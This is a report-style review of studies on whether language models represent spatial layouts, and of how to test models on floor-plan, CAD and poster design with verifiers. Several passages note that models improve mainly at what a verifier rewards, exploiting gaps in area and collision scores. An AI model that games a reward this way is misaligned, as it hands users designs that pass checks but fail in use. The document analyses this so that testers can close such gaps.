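The nonlinear probe could have computed some of the board state itself, but it failed on the untrained network, so training must have made the board much easier to read from the activations. Li and colleagues also changed the activations so that the probe read one square differently, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if they had not changed. The method worked even for boards that can't occur in a real game. This is strong evidence that the network used its record of the board to choose moves.

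The linear probe's poor results depended on what it was trained to predict. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that a linear probe works well if it predicts whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether it is black or white. A failed probe may therefore mean that the researcher chose the wrong frame of reference. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including Mistral and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned similar features of the board.

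These results show that a network can learn a spatial layout from sequences of symbols. But every Othello game uses the same board, and the networks were trained on huge numbers of games. A model given a description of a bedroom has to build a new layout from a few sentences.

### Geography learned from training text

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for maps of real places in Llama 2, a family of ordinary language models. They gave the models the names of 39,585 places around the world, such as "Caspian Sea", and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations for the last token of each name. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City.

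| Model | World, R² | United States, R² | New York City, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 |

Nonlinear probes did little better, scoring 0.926 on the world map for the larger model. To check whether the probes had relied on country labels, Gurnee and Tegmark trained them with one country left out at a time. They measured how often the probe put another place closer to a location than the place actually there. For the 70B model, this error rate rose from 7.1% to 16.4%, still far below the 50% expected by chance. The probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction from the others, but not in exactly the right place. The model therefore seems to encode more than countries, although Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that labels for other regions could produce the same result.

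They also changed one neuron's activation in Llama 2 7B and found that this changed the decade in which the model said a song, film or book appeared. The neuron tracked dates, so this experiment doesn't show that the model uses its map of places.

In *There is a globe in your LLM* (2024), the blogger jacob_drori repeated the work on Llama 3 8B with three-dimensional coordinates. The average error was 535 miles, excluding about 7,000 places whose country the model got wrong. Readers objected that simple word statistics also reveal geography, since the names of nearby places often appear together. This is a good reason not to treat the globe as a sign of deep understanding, but it doesn't show that the globe is absent, because a model could build an accurate map from those statistics.

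One can also draw a map from a model's answers, without a probe. In 2025, a blogger asked many models whether points spaced evenly over the globe were on land or water. With a point every two degrees, a map takes 180 × 90 = 16,200 questions. Where possible, the blogger shaded each point by how much probability the model gave to "Land" compared with "Water".

The smallest Qwen 2.5 model, with 500 million parameters, answered that everything was land. The 7-billion-parameter version produced smooth blobs roughly where the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania are, and the best large models drew recognisable continents. Since there was no probe, the geography must have come from the models.

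One objection is that latitudes and longitudes are common in training text, including Wikipedia articles about towns. The blogger expected memorisation to produce spikes of land around cities, and so took the smooth shapes as evidence against it. But a model could also produce smooth shapes by filling the gaps between memorised points. If 12° and 14° east are both land at some latitude, 13° east probably is too. The maps are good evidence that models can generalise from coordinates, but weaker evidence that they use anything like a map.

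A model can also know more than its answers show. A version of Qwen 2.5 with further training on code produced a much worse map than the ordinary version. It may have lost geographic knowledge or only become worse at answering the question. Probing both versions could help distinguish these explanations.

### Layouts built from a new description

A model can memorise where Paris is from its training text, so testing whether it builds a layout from a description requires scenes it couldn't have memorised, such as a new arrangement of objects around a desk. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) used sentences such as "The cup is above the table", made from 61 objects and six relations. They kept a tenth of the objects for testing. Their main model was Llama 3.2 3B.

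Linear probes identified the relation with an accuracy of 1.00 at all three layers tested. This is weak evidence that the model represents a layout, because each sentence states the relation, and a program that searched for the word "above" would do just as well.

The directions of the probes are more informative. In a coherent map, "above" and "below" should point in opposite directions. The table shows how many degrees each pair was from exactly opposite at layer 24, first with the full activations and then after PCA reduced them to three dimensions. Unrelated directions would be about 90° off.

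| Pair | All activations | After PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Above and below | 63° | 12° |
| Left and right | 15° | 5° |
| In front and behind | 84° | 6° |

Only left and right were close to opposite before PCA. Tehenan and colleagues conclude that the model has a small spatial map within a much larger set of activations. This is plausible, since the activations also have to encode things like words and grammar. But discarding dimensions can also make directions look more opposed than they are. If "above" were (1, 1) and "below" were (−1, 1), they would be at right angles, but dropping the second number would make them exact opposites. Repeating the analysis with six unrelated words would show how much of the pattern comes from the method.

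Combined directions gave similar results. The direction for "above and left" was 66° from the sum of the directions for "above" and "left" when computed from all the activations, and about 1° from it after PCA.

Tehenan and colleagues then added each direction to the model's activations just before it answered a question about where an object was. The model gave the intended answer every time for "above", "below" and "left", 79% of the time for "right", 62% for "in front" and 5% for "behind". The directions clearly affect the output, but they may only make the model more likely to produce a particular word. The evidence for a spatial representation would be stronger if steering the model to place the cup above the table also changed its answer to "Where is the table relative to the cup?" to "below".

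Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*. They placed objects on a grid and described the relations between neighbours, such as "The ball is left of the plane. The ball is below the shirt." They also wrote descriptions of four other subjects, including family trees and metro maps. They used a probe to look for a space in which the distance between two objects reflects the number of relations linking them, and the direction reflects the type of relation. The text doesn't give the distances between objects that aren't neighbours, so searching it for a word isn't enough to recover them.

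Related objects tend to appear close together in a description, so their positions in the text could also reveal the answer. Diego-Simón and colleagues therefore shuffled the sentences, added a list of the objects in a fixed order at the end, and took the activations from that list. They tested the probe on 50 arrangements not used to train it.

A probe on the middle layers of a text-only Llama model with 8 billion parameters predicted distances that had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the true ones, where 1 means all the distances are in the right order. The figure for types of relation was 0.50 to 0.70, depending on the subject. An untrained copy scored close to zero on both. This is much better evidence that a model can build a layout from text alone. But the scores fell as the number of objects grew, and fell considerably when the test used new object names, so part of what the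 probe learned was tied to particular words.

When the probe's errors were larger, the model tended to assign a lower probability to the right answer. Changing the activations along the probe's directions raised or lowered that probability, so the model seems to make some use of this structure.

### What a model plans before it draws

A model drawing a picture could plan the layout before it starts or work it out along the way. Nedungadi and colleagues tested this with 145 prompts from AM-Bench, the drawing benchmark described earlier. They saved the activations of all eight text-only models before the models wrote any code. They divided the canvas into a 6 × 6 grid and trained a linear probe to predict from these activations how often each model's drawings covered each cell. They averaged over several drawings because an open-ended prompt has many good answers.

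The words of a prompt like "a house on a hill" already suggest where things should go, so Nedungadi and colleagues compared the probe with one that received only a prompt's words, without their order. The activations gave better predictions for all eight models, with an average gain in R² of 0.164. When the researchers paired the activations with the wrong prompts, R² fell to about zero. Activations from before the first layer did no better than the words, so the gain came from the models' processing of the prompt.

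For two of the models, they also separated what the other seven models tended to draw from what was specific to the model itself.

| Part of the layout | Model | R² from words | R² from activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared with other models | GLM-4 32B | 0.289 | 0.550 |
| Shared with other models | Gemma 2 27B | 0.293 | 0.573 |
| Specific to the model | GLM-4 32B | −0.014 | 0.005 |
| Specific to the model | Gemma 2 27B | −0.029 | −0.005 |

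The probe could predict only the shared part. Each model also had consistent habits of its own, since half of its drawings predicted the other half well, but the probe couldn't detect these habits in the activations. Nedungadi and colleagues conclude that a model starts with a coarse plan that reflects what the prompt implies, and works out the details as it draws.

The evidence for a coarse plan is fairly good, though some of the gain may come from understanding the sentence, since a list of words without their order can't distinguish a square above a circle from a circle above a square. The evidence against a detailed plan is weaker, because a linear probe trained on 145 prompts could easily miss one.

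To study what happens during drawing, Nedungadi and colleagues took programs written by the same two models and cut them off after the first drawing command. They added the model's own next command, either unchanged or with new coordinates that put the shape somewhere the original program never drew. Then they let the model continue. The table shows how often the model kept drawing in cases where the unchanged command would have finished the picture.

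| Model | Shape in its original place | Shape moved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 32B | 43.8% | 84.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.5% | 41.2% |

Smaller moves had smaller effects, of 8 and 16 percentage points. Only the digits in the command changed, so the models must have been responding to the shape's position. This is good evidence that they keep track of what they have drawn.

The experiment is weaker evidence against a fixed plan. As Nedungadi and colleagues point out, a model following a plan should also draw more, because it should treat a misplaced shape as an error to correct. The drawings don't settle the question, since Gemma was more likely to draw in the place the shape had left, but GLM-4 was less likely to do so when the picture was otherwise finished. Because the experiment changed the code and not the activations, it also can't show whether the coarse plan affects the drawing. Changing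 the activations that encode the plan would test this directly.

### When the layout is there but the answer is wrong

Probes can help to explain a bad test score. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* gives both probe scores and accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on three kinds of multiple-choice question. The models had to answer immediately, without written working. These are the results in English:

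| What the model has to track | Qwen, R² | Qwen, accuracy | Llama, R² | Llama, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative positions | 0.37 | 49.0% | 0.38 | 4.0% |
| Coordinates after a series of moves | 0.40 | 62.0% | 0.39 | 2.0% |
| Heading after a series of turns | About 0 | 28.0% | About 0 | 2.0% |

The probes recovered positions about equally well from both models, but Llama got almost every question wrong. Its scores were so far below chance that it probably failed to answer in the required form. Someone who saw only the accuracy might wrongly conclude that Llama encoded no information about positions.

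The probes couldn't recover headings from either model, however, and Qwen's accuracy was close to chance. This suggests that the models lost track of the heading rather than failing to report it, which fits the trouble other models had with directions that depend on which way the traveller is facing. A nonlinear probe might still recover headings, as one recovered the board state in Othello-GPT.

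The position information also faded in the last layers. When the researchers replaced Qwen's middle-layer activations with those from a different series of moves, its answers shifted towards the result of those moves. The same change in the final layers had little effect. The model therefore uses the information, but may not carry enough of it through to the answer.

These methods require access to a model's activations, which outside researchers don't have for most leading commercial models. The models in the experiments above are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

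Even a probe with a high R² can make errors that matter at the scale of a room. Suppose the desk's *x* position varies between rooms with a standard deviation of 1 m. An R² of 0.9 leaves a tenth of the variance unexplained, so the probe's typical error is √0.1 m, or about 0.32 m. At an R² of 0.4, it is √0.6 m, or about 0.77 m. Both errors are larger than the 0.2 m strip where the desk overlapped the bed in the earlier example, so a probe could place the desk in roughly the right part of the room without showing whether the model's layout has space for it.

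## Judging whether a model can be relied on for design work

Most of the scores so far are averages over questions or objects, but someone furnishing a flat needs every piece in a workable place. Suppose a model places 30 pieces and gets each one right 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets all 30 right in about 21% of its attempts (0.95³⁰). At 99% per piece, the figure is 74%. To furnish nine flats out of ten without a mistake, the model would need to place each piece correctly 99.65% of the time.

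Errors in a layout often aren't independent. If a model misreads which wall has the door, it may misplace everything it arranges around the door. A model that places 95% of pieces correctly could, in the extreme case, get 95 flats out of 100 perfect and every piece in the other five wrong. It could also make one or two errors in each flat, so that no flat is usable. A tester has to count the flats without any errors to distinguish these cases.

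### Floor plans from a model trained with a verifier

Lara, Milios and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Floor Plan Design with LLMs via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, counted errors this way. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, a text-only model, to write floor plans. The user lists the rooms and their sizes, and says which should have a door between them. The model replies in JSON with the coordinates of each room's corners in metres.

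The training had two stages. The model first learned from real plans in RPLAN, a collection of 80,788 homes in Asia. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it wrote four plans for each request and a verifier gave each one a reward. A plan with overlapping rooms or unreadable JSON got zero. Any other plan got the average of two scores, one for having the right connections and one for total area:

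area score = max(0, 1 − |*A* − *A*\*| / *A*\*)

*A* is the area of the plan and *A*\* is the area requested. If the user asks for 80 m² and the model draws 72 m², the area score is 0.9, and if all the connections are also right, the reward is 0.95. Training then made plans with above-average rewards more likely.

The table shows how many plans had any overlapping rooms. Each figure covers 1,000 requests, and for each request the researchers kept whichever of ten plans had the least overlap. For the trained models, the training data included no plans with the number of rooms being tested.

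| Rooms | Three examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning on real plans | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 12% | 3% |
| 6 | 54% | 14% | 5% |
| 7 | 50% | 23% | 9% |
| 8 | 51% | 37% | 13% |

Reinforcement learning clearly helped, but about one in eight of the plans with eight rooms still had overlapping rooms. The overlaps covered less than 0.5% of the floor on average, so a tester who reported only the average area would barely notice them. Appearance is also a poor guide, since forty volunteers with no experience designing floor plans found the generated plans about as realistic as real ones.

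The model evidently fails on some requests almost every time, so generating more plans helped less than one might expect. When it made one plan for each eight-room request, 26% of the plans had overlaps. With ten attempts, all ten failed for 13% of requests, and with 100, all failed for 10%. If the attempts failed independently, all ten would fail for only about one request in 700,000. A user who gets ten bad plans is therefore better off repairing one or changing the request than asking again.

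The model also improved mainly at what the verifier rewarded. The reward covered total area but not the area of each room, and the average error in room area rose slightly during reinforcement learning, from 8% to 10% on eight-room plans. Lara and colleagues warn that they didn't check escape routes, accessibility, daylight, structure or building codes, so a high score doesn't mean a plan is ready to build.

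### Filling one floor of an apartment building

In *FLOORA*, Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka and colleagues (2026) worked on a larger problem at Autodesk, a design software company. Their model takes a building's outline and divides one floor into flats, corridors and cores, which contain the stairs and lifts. They started from a small Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and trained it on millions of computer-generated floors, then on about 10,000 layouts that architects had corrected. Finally, they used reinforcement learning with rewards from a verifier and a model of the architects' preferences.

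The verifier makes three geometric checks:

- Containment: every space lies inside the building's outline.
- Overlap: no two spaces cover the same floor.
- Coverage: the spaces together fill the whole floor.

Each check measures an error *e* as a fraction. An error of up to 1% gets full marks, and a larger one scores exp(−(*e* − 0.01)/0.01). With an overlap of 3%, for example, the score is exp(−2), or 0.14. The verifier combines the three scores by multiplying them and taking the cube root. If the other two checks are perfect, the result is 0.51, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.71, so one serious fault lowers the combined score more than it would lower an average. Coverage scores zero if too much of the layout lies outside the outline, so a model can't earn coverage marks by extending the layout far past the edges.

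Other checks require one to four cores and one to three corridors. At least 95% of the flats must have the right label, and at least 95% must be 30 m² or larger. The next table gives the share of real building outlines for which a model's layout passed every check.

| Model | One attempt | At least one of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| FLOORA, 0.6 billion parameters | 78.1% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33.3% | 68.2% |
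| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24.7% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.9% | 45.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 14.5% |

FLOORA's failures also cluster. Five independent attempts, each with a 78.1% chance of success, would produce at least one good layout 99.95% of the time.

The comparison favours FLOORA because its training rewarded passing these same checks. The general models received one worked example and a limit of 8,192 tokens, which may have been too few for long reasoning. The human judging is better evidence of a real advantage. Ten people who had not helped to train FLOORA chose the best of six layouts for each of 100 outlines, without knowing which model had drawn each layout. FLOORA received 89.3% of the votes, but even the best of the six layouts may not have been good enough to build.

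The verifier also doesn't test whether every flat shares an edge with a corridor, although the prompt for the general models requires it, so a floor with a flat that nobody can reach could pass. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues report that some of the general models' layouts did pass despite poorly connected corridors. The 1% tolerance may also be too generous. If it applies to the whole floor, a floor of 1,000 m² could have 10 m² of overlap, the size of a bedroom, and still get full marks.

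### What the standard score for floor plans misses

Researchers usually judge floor-plan generators by a score called Compatibility. It counts the changes needed to turn the connections in the finished plan into the ones requested, so a perfect score is zero. If the user wants a bedroom off the living room and the model puts it off the kitchen, the score is 2, because one connection must be removed and another added. On eight-room plans, the model from Lara and colleagues averaged 0.15, compared with 2.5 for the best earlier system they cite.

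Compatibility takes no account of the shape of a room. Shao (2026), in *Where Generated Floor Plans Stop*, tested whether it nevertheless predicts which plans have normally shaped rooms. Shao works at the architecture firm Skidmore, Owings & Merrill and adapted two shape checks from its layout software:

- Squareness is a room's short side divided by its long side, measured on its bounding box.
- Compactness is 4π*A*/*P*², where *A* is the room's area and *P* its perimeter. A circle scores 1, and long or jagged rooms score much less.

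Building codes set no limits for either measure, so Shao based the limits on built homes. Each check rejects a plan if any room falls below the limit, and Shao set the limits so that each check alone rejects 5% of built plans. A limit that rejected the worst 5% of *rooms* would have rejected about 30% of *plans*, which is the rate expected for seven-room homes if rooms fail independently (1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.30).

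One rejected plan is of a real Swiss apartment with a kitchen of 1.30 by 4.57 m. The kitchen's squareness is 1.30 / 4.57 = 0.285, below the minimum of 0.304 for kitchens. It would pass if it were 9 cm wider. If the kitchen is a plain rectangle, its compactness is 4π × 5.94 / 11.74² = 0.54, above the minimum of 0.32, so only the squareness check rejects it. Someone built this kitchen, so failing the check shows that its shape is unusual but doesn't show that people can't use it. Shao didn't ask architects whether they would accept the rejected plans.

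The squareness check alone rejected 33.7% of the plans from the generator House-GAN++, compared with about 5% of built homes. Shao then looked at House-GAN++ and its predecessor, House-GAN, which produced almost all the generated plans that passed. When a passing plan is compared with a failing one, both picked at random, the passing plan has the better Compatibility score between 43% and 53% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%, so the score barely predicts which plans pass.

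None of the four generators in the audit was a language model, and Shao found no published set of plans from Lara and colleagues to check. The audit is therefore evidence about the score rather than about language models. A Compatibility of 0.15 means the doors almost always connect the right rooms, but the rooms could still be too narrow to furnish.

### Parts that run and parts that match

To design a mechanical part, a language model usually writes a program that builds the shape. The program may run without errors and still build the wrong part. *Text2CAD-Bench* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether the code ran and whether it built the right shape, using 600 parts. The models wrote code for CadQuery, a Python library for solid shapes, and could retry up to three times after an error. If the code produced a valid shape, a separate program compared it with the reference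 by IoU, using volumes instead of areas.

In the table below, "no shape" is the share of parts for which the model never produced a valid solid. Advanced parts need operations such as sweeping a profile along a curve.

| Model | Simple parts: no shape | Simple parts: IoU | Advanced parts: no shape | Advanced parts: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 0.59 | 68.0% | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13.3% | 0.54 | 69.0% | 0.17 |
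| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.3% | 0.54 | 70.0% | 0.25 |
| Text2CAD | 11.0% | 0.08 | 2.0% | 0.04 |

Text2CAD, a small model built for this kind of work, would rank first in a test that checked only whether the output was valid. It produced a valid solid for 98% of the advanced parts, but the solids had almost nothing in common with the ones requested.

The average IoU can also be misleading because it leaves out parts for which the model produced no shape. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a different kind of command instead of CadQuery, its IoU on simple parts rose from 0.54 to 0.71. But its failure rate rose from 13.3% to 67.3%, so the higher average probably covers only the easiest parts. If each failure counts as zero, the average falls from 0.47 (0.867 × 0.54) to 0.23 (0.327 × 0.71).

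For edits to an existing part, a tester also needs to know how well the unedited part would score, because a small edit leaves most of the part unchanged. In *LLM4CAD-Editor*, Sun and Sha (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to edit parts. When the instruction gave an exact change, such as a new length, 96.3% of its edits were valid programs and their average IoU with the intended result was 0.935. When the instruction described a purpose, such as making a part stronger, the average was 0.708. If the task is to lengthen a 100 mm bar to 105 mm, returning the original bar gives an IoU of 100 / 105, or about 0.95, which is higher than the model's average for exact changes.

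### Measuring a part and repairing it

*CADSmith* (Barkley, Loghmani and Barati Farimani, 2026) used measurements to correct parts as well as to score them. Claude Sonnet first turns a request into a plan with dimensions, then writes the CadQuery code using the library's documentation. If the code fails, Sonnet gets the error message and tries again. If it runs, a geometry program measures the part's size and volume, counts its faces and edges, and checks that the solid is watertight. A stronger model, Claude Opus, compares these measurements and three pictures of the part with the request, then lists what is wrong. Sonnet revises the code, and the cycle repeats up to five times.

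The system was tested on 100 parts. In the next table, Chamfer distance measures how far apart the surfaces of the finished and reference parts are, so lower is better.

| Method | Code ran | Median IoU | Mean Chamfer distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, without the system | 95% | 0.81 | 28.37 |
| System without pictures | 99% | 0.96 | 18.19 |
| Full system | 100% | 0.96 | 0.74 |

The full system accepted 88 of the 100 parts without geometric repair. Repairs to the other 12 could hardly have raised the median so far, so the planning step and the documentation must explain much of the rise. The pictures mattered for a few badly wrong parts, which had plausible measurements but the wrong shape. On the 25 most complex parts, removing the pictures raised the mean distance from 1.42 to 49.68.

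One bad part, the frame of a small drone, passed every check. It had an IoU of 0.985 and the system accepted it on the first attempt, but there were small gaps between the arms and the hub. Barkley and colleagues say it would not be suitable for manufacturing. If the gaps separate the arms completely, a program could catch the fault by counting the solids, because there would be five instead of one.

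### Posters and the limits of a layout reward

Page layout has fewer hard rules, so its scores depend more on how someone translates good design into numbers. In *From Pixels to Policies*, Li, Petrangeli and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to arrange text, logos and backing panels on posters. The system, LaySPA, works from a list of the items to place and rectangles around the parts of the background they shouldn't cover, such as a face or a product. It receives no image of the poster.

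The reward has separate parts for valid output, for the quality of the layout and for its IoU with a human designer's version. Training raised the score for valid output by 14%, for alignment by 63% and for even spacing by 73%, and it reduced collisions by 36%. The model evidently learned more than how to write correct JSON. However, most of these measures were also part of the reward, and they have loopholes:

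- The alignment score is highest when every item is at the centre of the page. A poster with everything in one pile would score perfectly on this measure, although it would lose marks for collisions and spread.
- The collision score is 1 minus the IoU of two items. If a logo lies entirely on a face that is 20 times as large, the IoU is 1/20 and the score is 0.95, even if the logo covers the eyes.

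Li and colleagues also used measures from earlier research on posters. LaySPA ranked second on these measures, behind the specialised model PosterLlama and ahead of GPT-4o, both of which are given the image. This supports the claim that the training improved the layouts. LaySPA did worst when most of the reward came from matching the human version, though the test may exaggerate this because it scored the layouts on the other parts of the reward.

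### Whether general layout scores predict design work

There is little evidence that a buyer can skip this kind of testing by choosing a model that does well on a general test of spatial reasoning. None of the design studies above also gave its models a general test such as FloorplanQA or SCBench, the set of construction and planning puzzles described earlier.

Two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, appear in both Snap's benchmark and the FLOORA comparison. They answered 71 and 70 of Snap's 80 questions correctly, respectively, but passed only 33.3% and 24.7% of the time when given one attempt at each real building outline. Two models are too few to show whether the rankings agree, but a score near 90% on short questions didn't guarantee a usable floor.

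The most direct evidence comes from the last level of Text2CAD-Bench, which has 100 practical designs such as medical devices and consumer products. GLM-4.6V, a model that reads images, used eight pictures of each part to score it out of ten for five kinds of feature and for overall similarity to the intended design. Wang and colleagues conclude that precision on the standard parts doesn't predict the quality of these designs. The table leaves out Gemini 3 Flash because several of its precision scores are identical to another model's, which may be a copying error.

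| Model | IoU on simple parts | Practical designs: no shape | Average feature mark | Overall similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 61% | 4.0 | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.54 | 54% | 4.0 | 8.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.54 | 55% | 4.0 | 8.3 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 0.45 | 81% | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| GLM 4.7 | 0.44 | 50% | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-max | 0.40 | 62% | 4.1 | 6.9 |

The feature marks support the paper's conclusion, since the three most precise models have the lowest averages. But the similarity marks are evidence against it, because the same three models are clearly ahead. The models' averages also cover different sets of designs. MiniMax's come from the 19 designs for which it produced a shape, which may have been the easiest.

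Six models are too few to show whether layout scores predict design results. Even with seven, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the usual 5% level. A better study would give a few dozen models a layout test and a design task under the same conditions, then check whether the layout test predicts the design results better than an ordinary coding test does. Until then, a general layout score is useful for ruling out weak models, but a designer still has to test the remaining ones on the actual work.

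### A procedure for checking each design

A designer can also use a model that often makes mistakes, provided that something catches them. The studies above suggest this procedure:

1. Write the requirements as rules that a program can measure.
2. Write a verifier for each rule and test it on designs known to be good or bad.
3. Run every check and send the model the measured errors to repair.
4. Run every check again after each repair.
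5. Ask a person to review whatever the rules don't cover.

In the 4 by 3 m bedroom from the start of the report, the model has put the bed in the north-west corner and the desk against the north wall, from x = 1.8 to 3.2, so that they overlap. The occupant wants at least 0.6 m between them. Suppose the room also has a door in the east wall, from y = 2.2 to 2.9, which needs 0.7 m of clear floor to open.

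| Rule | Original layout | Desk moved east | Desk moved to the south wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything inside the room | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| No overlap | Fail (0.14 m²) | Pass | Pass |
| At least 0.6 m between bed and desk | Fail | Pass (0.6 m) | Pass (0.7 m) |
| At least 0.7 m clear at the door | Pass (0.8 m) | Fail (0 m) | Pass |
| Desk against the north wall | Pass | Pass | Fail |

A useful error message gives the model a number. "The desk must move 0.8 m east" is easier to act on than "the furniture is too close together". Suppose the model moves the desk and fixes the two rules the layout had broken, but the desk now blocks the door. A program that rechecked only those two rules would accept the room.

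The rules conflict, so more attempts won't help. Against the north wall, the desk has to start at x = 2.6 or further east to clear the bed, but at x = 1.9 or further west to clear the door. The program should stop after a few rounds and report which rules it couldn't satisfy together. If the occupant gives up the north wall, the desk can stand against the south wall, from x = 0 to 1.4, and the room passes the other four rules.

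The rules also have to prevent false repairs. Deleting the desk would remove the overlap and clear the door, so the rules need to require that every requested item is present at full size. Similarly, when a program repaired layouts for their training data, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues discarded a repair if any corridor or core lost more than 20% of its area or any flat lost more than half.

Verifiers need testing too. Running them on built designs, as Shao did, shows how often they reject something that people have accepted in practice. Running them on deliberately broken designs, such as a flat with no access to a corridor, shows which faults they miss. If a model revises a design until it passes every check, those results are no longer independent evidence that the design is good, so it helps to keep a few checks out of the repair loop.

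Some layouts will have faults that no rule describes. The bedroom's new desk might stand in front of a radiator or in the darkest corner, and the program would accept it because nobody had mentioned heating or light. For a building, qualified people also have to review matters such as structure and fire escape, which the verifiers above don't cover.

The time this review takes is a useful measure. The architects who rated layouts for FLOORA gave 4 out of 5 to a layout they could correct in about a minute and 1 out of 5 to a layout that would take more than five minutes. A design firm could record correction times for its own projects and compare them with the time its staff need to draw a layout from scratch.
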